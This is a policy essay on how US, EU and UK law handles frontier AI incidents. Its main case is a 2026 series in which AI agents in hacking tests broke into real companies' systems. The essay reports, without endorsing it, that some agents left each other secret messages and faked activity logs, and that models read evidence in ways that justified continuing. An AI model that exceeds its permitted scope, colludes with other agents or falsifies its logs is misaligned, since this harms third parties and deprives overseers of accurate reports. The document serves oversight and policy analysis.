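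- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it had concluded that the target was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic's first search missed it.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended its hacking tests the same day and had identified the first three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it notified the contractor and tried to notify the three companies affected. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic published its report on 30 July.

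### Who had to be told?

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. For incidents that Anthropic identified on 24 July, the 15-day deadline would have been 8 August.

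That deadline applied only if the break-ins were critical safety incidents, which California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as any of four things:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The act sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
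3. A developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), the models had arguably deceived OpenAI, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But it was hard to argue that a break-in with limited damage had materially increased the risk of catastrophe, so the paper concludes that OpenAI was arguably not obliged to report it.

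State officials agreed. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings strengthen the evidence of deception, but the condition about catastrophic risk must still be met. Anthropic had a stronger case for not reporting, because its investigators found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions.

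Other laws put the duty to report on the company that was attacked. State breach laws may require it to warn customers whose personal data was taken, and federal rules on cyber attacks may require further reports. These duties were of little use while the victims did not know about the break-ins. Claude's developer knew before they did, and no law clearly required it to tell them.

California lawmakers chose the high threshold deliberately. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable, since thousands of trivial reports would make the serious ones hard to find, but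 a law intended to give early warning is of limited use if most reports have to wait until someone is injured.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered OpenAI's incident. It might have, because its reportable events included a model acting on its own and a serious failure of controls. But those events were reportable only if they increased the risk of critical harm, so lawyers could have had much the same argument. The bill also required annual outside audits, which would have been a clearer gain.

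### Who could order a change?

SB 53 does not give any official the power to halt a developer's tests. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty if a large developer breaks its own published safety framework, and could try to get a court order under the state's general business laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI incident.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more than the law clearly required, but each decided what to change and set the terms on which outsiders could inspect it. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Anthropic promised METR wider access for at least eight weeks, including to employees, who could share confidential information.

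Anthropic's later findings also show the weakness of a single early report. In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with Claude's values and judgement. In September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, it found that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. A report filed in July would have contained the mistaken account. SB 53 allows developers to amend their reports but does not require them to, and it requires little more in a report than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

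Legal deadlines also start when an incident is discovered. The January break-in came to light about seven months later, so even a 72-hour rule would not have produced a report before August. OpenAI's publicity did more than any deadline to uncover Anthropic's incidents. Similarly, in the AIG case, the OTS could have examined the swaps years before it understood them. A duty to search test records regularly would address late discovery better than a shorter deadline.

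### The FTC's subpoenas

The FTC had no specific power over AI safety, so it used its general power over unfair or deceptive conduct. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

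A subpoena can reach a good deal that SB 53 leaves out. The FTC can ask about an incident in which nobody was hurt, and it can require a company to hand over internal records, not just a summary. It can then sue on either of two grounds:

- **Deception.** The company misled consumers about something that mattered to them. If a developer had advertised that it tested dangerous models only in sealed environments, an open internet connection could make that claim deceptive.
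- **Unfairness.** The company's conduct caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. The FTC has used this ground against companies with poor data security.

The unfairness ground fits the break-ins better, because the victims had not relied on any promise from Anthropic. But the victims were businesses, and the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers. The damage from the known incidents may also have been too small to count as substantial.

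The FTC's remedies are also limited. It cannot license models, and its orders must be specific. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required "reasonable" data security without specifying what the company had to do. An order to test AI models "safely" could fail for the same reason, and the FTC may not have the technical staff to write a more specific one.

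Companies often settle with the FTC before a court rules, so the agency can have more influence than its formal powers suggest. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, Axios reported. If Anthropic settled and later broke the settlement order, the FTC could seek penalties.

When FDA officials extended drug law to engineered animals, they could still ask only the questions that drug law allows. The FTC's authority over AI is limited in much the same way. It can ask whether a developer misled or injured consumers, but it has no mandate to ask whether a model that has injured nobody is too dangerous to build.

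### Three state laws

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's approach. The details below on New York's law come from the news service The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026), and those on Illinois's audits come from the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

| | Who is covered | Reportable incidents | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The four categories above | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; no compulsory audit; up to $1 million per violation |
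| New York RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same definition | Report within 72 hours; no compulsory audit; up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315, in force from the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Same definition | Incident reports; independent audits every year from 2028 |

All three laws concern capabilities more than uses. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. In California, they must also follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving officials ways to check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes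 faster than detailed rules can.

California's law applies to models trained with more than a set number of calculations. Like USDA's rule for engineered crops, which depended on where a plant's new DNA came from, this threshold is based on how a product was made rather than what it can do. A developer can usually tell in advance whether the law will apply, but training methods that need fewer calculations could produce a dangerous model below the threshold.

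Because the states copied the definition of an incident, a company will not have to decide separately whether the same event counts in New York and California, as it must with many federal rules on cyber attacks. But the states also copied the definition's gap, so Arnold and Llerena's doubts about OpenAI's break-in apply equally to all three laws, and two more regulators would add little protection against such an event.

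SB 53 defines critical safety incidents inconsistently. Its whistleblower section counts the theft of model weights if it causes loss of property, while its reporting section requires death or injury. The act's penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under the act if it fails to. For a developer just above that threshold, the maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

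Information may also fail to reach the agencies that need it. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. State officials may pass incident reports on to the federal government, but the act gives no similar permission for these summaries and requires the office to restrict access to them. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits because federal officials usually handle risks to national security. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid, but it could also leave a warning with an office that has no power to act on it.

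Whether companies obey the law is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model that it rated a high cyber security risk. At the August hearing, assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Illinois's audits should give officials better evidence, but the first will not come until 2028.

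California has started to revise its approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face incident. In September, the governor ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026).

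The CFTC's conditions for exempting swaps no longer matched the market after seven years, but SB 53's definition of an incident looked too narrow within seven months of taking effect. The act requires California's technology department to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, and nobody has a standing duty to review what counts as an incident.

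State regulation is more workable for AI than it would be in biotechnology or finance because there are few frontier developers. The GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that the three states could set a national standard in practice, because many of these companies will probably follow the strictest common rules everywhere. A state office could plausibly know every developer it regulates. But officials would depend on a few companies for nearly all their information, and those companies have a strong interest in how officials interpret it.

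### Federal proposals

The Trump administration regards state rules as a threat to AI development. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state regulation of frontier models. Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the department must convince a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Congress could override state laws directly by passing a new statute.

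A provision of SB 53 could reduce such conflict. California can designate a federal law, rule or guidance document with equivalent reporting standards, and developers can choose to follow it instead of the state's own standards. A developer that does so but fails to meet the federal standard breaks California law, so the state could make voluntary federal guidance binding on developers that opt in. KPMG, the accounting firm, says it is unclear whether deferring to federal standards would protect state laws from challenge.

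Members of Congress have proposed several replacements. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House as H.R. 9925, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI, according to Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. Three drafts differ in how much power they would give the government:

| Draft | Federal authority | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (June) | Would write existing federal programmes into law | Would override state AI laws for three years |
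| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | A legal duty of care for AI companies, and power to block unsafe models | Would override state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | The government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Would override some state laws |

Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the House draft has support from both parties. Writing the existing programmes into law would make them harder for a new President to abolish. But a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress wrote CAISI's present role into law without adding to it, the centre would still depend on developers' consent.

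The Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would go much further towards closing the legal gap. Its duty of care would also apply to companies before anything went wrong, whereas the state reporting rules mostly do not.

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than what Congress was already considering, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). They were right to criticise the test for blocking a model, which required proof of an imminent catastrophe. Government lawyers would have struggled to prove that after Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, since Anthropic's own investigators found the behaviour serious but narrow. Such a high threshold could repeat SB 53's mistake with the much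 more important power to block a model.

Involving a judge would still help prevent abuse, because the federal government buys AI as well as overseeing it. An official who could block a model without going to court might use that power to win a contract dispute, and the Pentagon and Anthropic have already clashed over the use of AI for surveillance. Congress could reduce the danger by allowing a short emergency suspension that a court had to review quickly.

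Supporters of federal authority say states lack the expertise and legitimacy to handle threats to national security. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, wants a federal AI Safety Institute with power to regulate how developers train models. The argument for a federal regulator is strong, but it does not settle whether state laws should end when the federal law passes or only once the new regulator is working.

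If Congress enacted a three-year override in early 2027 and it covered Illinois's law, the state could not enforce its audit requirement until 2030. Developers would avoid two years of compulsory audits unless the federal law required its own. Congress left a similar gap in 2017, when it repealed the FCC's broadband privacy rules without restoring the FTC's authority over providers.

A federal clause that overrides state laws on "artificial intelligence" could remove rules on hiring, faked videos and police surveillance, even if the federal law dealt only with catastrophic risks. Anthropic admitted that its own clause was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Congress could limit the override to state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 already uses almost the same wording to override city and county rules.

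## AI in Europe: sector authorities and central bodies

The European Union has powers over AI models that American regulators lack. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand access to a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer. Authorities in the 27 member states oversee most products built on such models, and many of these authorities already regulate a sector such as banking or health. The act therefore covers both capabilities and uses, but it depends on a central office and many national authorities sharing information with each other.

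### Two levels of supervision

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many other products. The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* reproduces, excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they go on the market. Anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU must document how it was trained and tested. Developers must also assess and reduce risks if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

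Only the Commission can enforce these duties, through its AI Office. It can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model and request access to the source code, according to an EU implementing regulation. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

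The rules for products built on a model, which the act calls AI systems, depend on how the products are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components for robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts CVs among the "high-risk" uses. Companies that make high-risk products must manage the risks, keep technical records and let a person oversee the system. National "market surveillance authorities", a term from product safety law, check that they do.

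### One model in two products

Suppose an American developer supplies a model to two European companies. One builds software that ranks job applicants and sells it to an employer. The other builds a device that helps doctors read scans and sells it to a hospital.

| Authority | Whom it supervises | What its officials can see |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's AI Office | The developer | The model, its documentation and its test results |
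| National authority for hiring tools | The software company and the employer | The software's records, test data and incident reports |
| National authority for medical devices | The device company and the hospital | The same for the device |
| Data protection authority | Anyone handling applicants' or patients' personal data | How they use that data |
| Equality body | Employers who may be discriminating | What the hiring authority passes on, and whatever its own laws let it demand |

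If the software begins to mark down applicants with foreign names, the cause may lie in the software or in the model underneath. No authority in the table can see everything it would need to find out, so the act provides several routes for information:

1. **From the developer to the product companies.** Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes how the developer must tell companies that build on the model what they need to meet their own duties. The software company then writes instructions for the employer, who must keep the system's logs for at least six months.
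2. **From the software company to the national authority.** The company must report serious incidents.
3. **From the AI Office to the national authority.** If national officials cannot finish an investigation because they lack information about the model, they can apply to the AI Office. It must reply within 30 days, under a provision that the German data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces.
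4. **From the national authority to the equality body.** The equality body can ask for any documents it needs for its own work.

The third route is much stronger than the memorandum between the SEC and the CFTC, under which each agency shares information at its own discretion. But the AI Office only has to supply information it considers relevant, and national officials who have never seen the model may not know what to ask for.

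Sector authorities may also fail to share information with one another. If the medical device authority finds a fault in the model, it may not know that a hiring tool uses the same model. National authorities must cooperate with the AI Office and inform one another about general-purpose systems that customers can use directly for a high-risk purpose, such as a chatbot that an employer asks to rank CVs. That duty does not obviously cover a fault in a specialised device, although general product safety law has its own system of alerts.

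A company that retrains a model for its own purposes might count as the developer of a new model. A firm that adapts a model for medical diagnosis, for example, could then come under the AI Office as well as the device authority. Teichmann calls for guidance on when a firm counts as a developer. The Commission offered some in July 2025, suggesting that a firm becomes one if its retraining uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Few firms will come close to that, so most will have only national supervisors, however much they change the model's behaviour.

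### Late national authorities

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Most missed the deadline, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026). The act lets each government organise supervision as it likes, and governments have chosen data protection authorities, telecoms regulators, cyber security agencies and others.

In March 2026, national officials were struggling to coordinate regulators with different structures and too few staff, and they saw a risk of inconsistent enforcement, Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*. They put most hope in a single contact point in each country and stronger coordination at EU level, but expected no quick solution. Stavros Tsiakkouris, an official at Cyprus's digital ministry, said "we need to respect" the different national structures.

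Some governments have since caught up. Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026) reported that Germany's law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline, and gives a central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks. In Denmark, new rules on chatbots and manipulated images began to apply in August, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the government had not yet designated a national supervisor, so Danes could not complain to a domestic authority.

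Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. In his view, differences in enforcement now threaten the EU's single market more than differences in national rules do. A company that sells the same ranking software in Germany and Denmark faces the same requirements in both countries, but how closely authorities check compliance could vary a good deal.

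### Ireland's 15 authorities

Ireland has spread the work more widely than most countries. It has 15 national competent authorities under the act, according to The Irish Times (2026). RPC's *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* lists several, including the central bank, the media regulator and the regulator of health products. In the running example, a company selling the scan reader in Ireland would deal with officials who already know medical devices.

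The Irish government's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* adds an independent body, the AI Office of Ireland, as "Single Point of Contact and central coordinating authority". It is separate from the Commission's AI Office. According to the law firm Matheson's *A deep dive into the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, the Irish office will help the 15 authorities share information, support joint investigations, and give the authorities access to technical and legal experts. It will also keep a register of serious incidents, which could let its staff notice that a hiring tool and a medical device had failed in similar ways.

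The authorities can sign cooperation agreements that divide responsibilities between them. They must notify ministers of these agreements and publish them, so outsiders can see which authority has taken on which responsibilities.

Funding is a weakness of Ireland's plan. An earlier version would have let the authorities charge the companies they regulate, but the government dropped that levy, and the minister told the Irish senate that the authorities would work within their existing budgets. A health regulator that has to choose between inspecting medicines and learning how language models fail will probably choose the medicines. This situation is close to Buzbee's regulatory commons, although Ireland has at least assigned each authority a share of the work.

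The timetable also shows that a country can name its regulators before they have the power to enforce the rules. Ireland designated existing regulators in 2025, but they needed the new law to inspect companies and impose penalties. The government published the bill on 17 June 2026, and the lower house passed it within two weeks. The president's office later announced its signature in *President Connolly signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, and ministers had chosen the new office's chairwoman and board by early August, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). By then the EU had amended the AI Act, and ministers were planning a second bill to reflect the changes.

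### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Its main effect was to postpone the rules for high-risk products:

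| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| The Commission's powers over models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to two problems: the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, and national authorities were not appointed on time. Governments that were late in appointing these authorities therefore helped postpone the rules the authorities would have enforced.

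Products already on sale when the postponed high-risk rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If the software company starts selling its ranking tool in November 2027, for example, it can keep selling the same version without meeting those rules. The exemption spares companies from redesigning products they had lawfully sold, but it also gives them a reason to leave old systems unchanged.

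The Omnibus also shifted power to the AI Office. The original act let the AI Office supervise a product if one company had developed both the product and its model. The amendment makes that power exclusive and extends it to companies in the same group. If the American developer sold its own ranking software instead of supplying the European company, the AI Office alone would supervise the developer, and the national authority would supervise only the employer. The AI Office also has exclusive power over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

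Legislators exempted several fields with specialised supervisors from central supervision, including medical devices, critical infrastructure and much of finance and law enforcement. A company could therefore answer to the national device authority for a tool that reads medical scans and to Brussels for another product. For machinery, by contrast, the Omnibus leaves AI almost entirely to the existing machinery law, which the Commission must update by August 2028.

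When the AI Office has exclusive power over a developer, a national authority that suspects a violation can only ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. If Irish officials reported a biased ranking tool on 1 March, they might not learn until 1 July whether the AI Office would investigate, though they could still take action against Irish employers who used it. Exclusive power spares the developer 27 separate investigations, but if the AI Office misses a danger or is too busy to act, nobody else can order the developer to fix it.

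Legal limits on the use of information could also slow enforcement. The AI Office may use what it collects in these investigations only to enforce the AI Act. The Commission also enforces a separate EU law on the content and conduct of large online platforms. According to the Omnibus's preamble, officials may use evidence gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies from open-ended searches, but it can prevent two teams in the same institution from using each other's evidence.

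### Mythos and the summer's break-ins

Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at attacking computer systems, appeared in spring 2026. Developers' duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. That spring, it could ask Anthropic for information but could not fine the company for refusing. National authorities had no power over the model.

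Other regulators could deal only with the possible victims. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to manage their technology risks and report major incidents to financial supervisors. A supervisor worried about Mythos could therefore press a bank to repair its software faster, and cybersecurity authorities could do the same with energy companies and hospitals. None of them could require Anthropic to test the model further or to limit who could use it.

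The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, one of them by Mythos 5, came just before the new powers began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking both companies for more information. A spokesperson said its questions covered the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

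These questions are better than the ones SB 53 requires developers to answer, and the Commission did not first have to show that the incidents met a similar threshold. The companies also dealt with one European authority on these matters, rather than separate federal and state inquiries as in the United States.

The pace is less impressive, as the Commission was still gathering facts four months after the disclosures. The AI Board, where national governments coordinate and advise the Commission, met on 18 November and expected to meet again in early March. Meeting every few months may be often enough for sharing information about enforcement, but it is too slow for an emergency such as Mythos 5's malicious package, which reached outside systems within about an hour. Any rapid response would depend on the AI Office and on direct contact between national agencies.

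The AI Office also had few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the office but sets no number. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

Some of the models involved may fall outside the act. An internal research model carried out one of Anthropic's break-ins, and the act's definition excludes models used only for research before they go on sale. The Commission could argue that a developer's duty to manage risk begins during development if it intends to sell the result. That argument would be much harder to make for a model the developer never means to sell, even though such a model can break into a European company's computers just as easily.

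### Britain's four regulators and AI agents

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In 2023 the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness and accountability, within their own fields. Four of them coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the competition authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the data protection regulator and Ofcom, which regulates communications.

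In 2026 the forum published a paper on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *DRCF*, a briefing on the paper by the law firm Ashurst, describes five levels of autonomy: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. A tool might summarise a document, while an operator might process expense claims and make the payments. The briefing describes the top two levels as largely theoretical, but that already looks out of date after the summer's break-ins.

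One example in the briefing involves all four regulators. An AI agent for making payments uses personal data to commit fraud on a digital service, such as a streaming platform. The Financial Conduct Authority would be concerned with the payment, the data protection regulator with the personal data, and Ofcom with the platform. The competition authority, which also protects consumers, would be concerned with the customer's losses. Each regulator might start an investigation at a different time and expect different changes from the company.

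The paper also shows how existing legal definitions can cover new products. An agent that collects information from several websites for its user might count as a search engine under Britain's Online Safety Act. A company that built a price comparison assistant could therefore be regulated by Ofcom, which it may not have expected, and would have to assess the risk of users seeing illegal content.

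The four regulators maintain that existing law applies to agents. However, the forum acknowledged in an April blog post that the challenges of agentic AI were outpacing existing oversight, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). Firms had told the forum that they wanted regulators to coordinate and to base rules on how autonomous a system is.

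The forum can help with the first of these. Its members can publish joint research, compare plans and agree informally who should go first. But it has no powers of its own, so it cannot make rules, give orders to companies or settle disputes between members.

The forum's membership also leaves gaps. Of its members, only the data protection regulator would have an obvious role in overseeing the ranking software and the scan reader. Britain's medical device regulator and its equality commission are not members. The underlying model has no regulator either. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it is a research body and cannot order a developer to change one.

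### A dedicated regulator or support for existing ones?

In *From principles to practice* (2025), Oscar Borgogno and Alessandra Perrazzelli of Italy's central bank make the case for existing authorities. They argue that AI affects too many fields for each authority to deal with alone, and that governments are unlikely to agree on common laws soon. They therefore want supervisors to share expertise, at home and across borders. They also want arrangements ready in advance, because an AI failure could spread faster than past market crises. The Irish government's distributed model rests on much the same reasoning.

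Some of their evidence also supports a central regulator. They cite surveys indicating that nearly half of the outside AI models in use come from three providers. If many banks depend on one model, a fault in it could affect all of them at once, and no bank supervisor could make the developer fix it.

Supporters of central authority want different things. In Britain, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes has proposed a dedicated AI Authority, but much of its work would be checking that existing regulators cover AI and looking for gaps. Spain set up a specialised AI agency in 2023. An open letter to EU leaders, signed by The Future Society, two other groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, concentrates on the most powerful models. Citing Mythos, the signatories want the Commission to use its full powers, including fining companies and removing models from the market. They also want it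 to independently check developers' claims about their computing power and test results.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because sector regulators and AI specialists cannot easily replace each other. A health regulator knows what a missed tumour means for a patient, while an AI specialist knows how to test whether a model can break into a computer. The Omnibus reflects this by moving oversight of some AI products to the AI Office and returning machinery to its own sector's law.

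The European record so far favours a central regulator for models. The Commission's powers began on time, and within four months it was questioning two leading developers. Product supervision fell behind, but that is weak evidence against sector regulators, because a new AI agency in every country would also have needed laws, staff and money. Ireland named existing regulators a year before it had a board for its new central office. Britain's single financial regulator also shows that clear responsibility does not guarantee good supervision.

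Both kinds of authority need people who understand the technology, who are scarce. The Omnibus lets the AI Office borrow experts from national authorities that agree to lend them. National authorities can consult the EU's scientific panel, though they may have to pay for its advice. For a small country, that is probably cheaper than hiring its own specialists, but Irish authorities would have to pay the fees from budgets that the government has decided not to increase with a levy.
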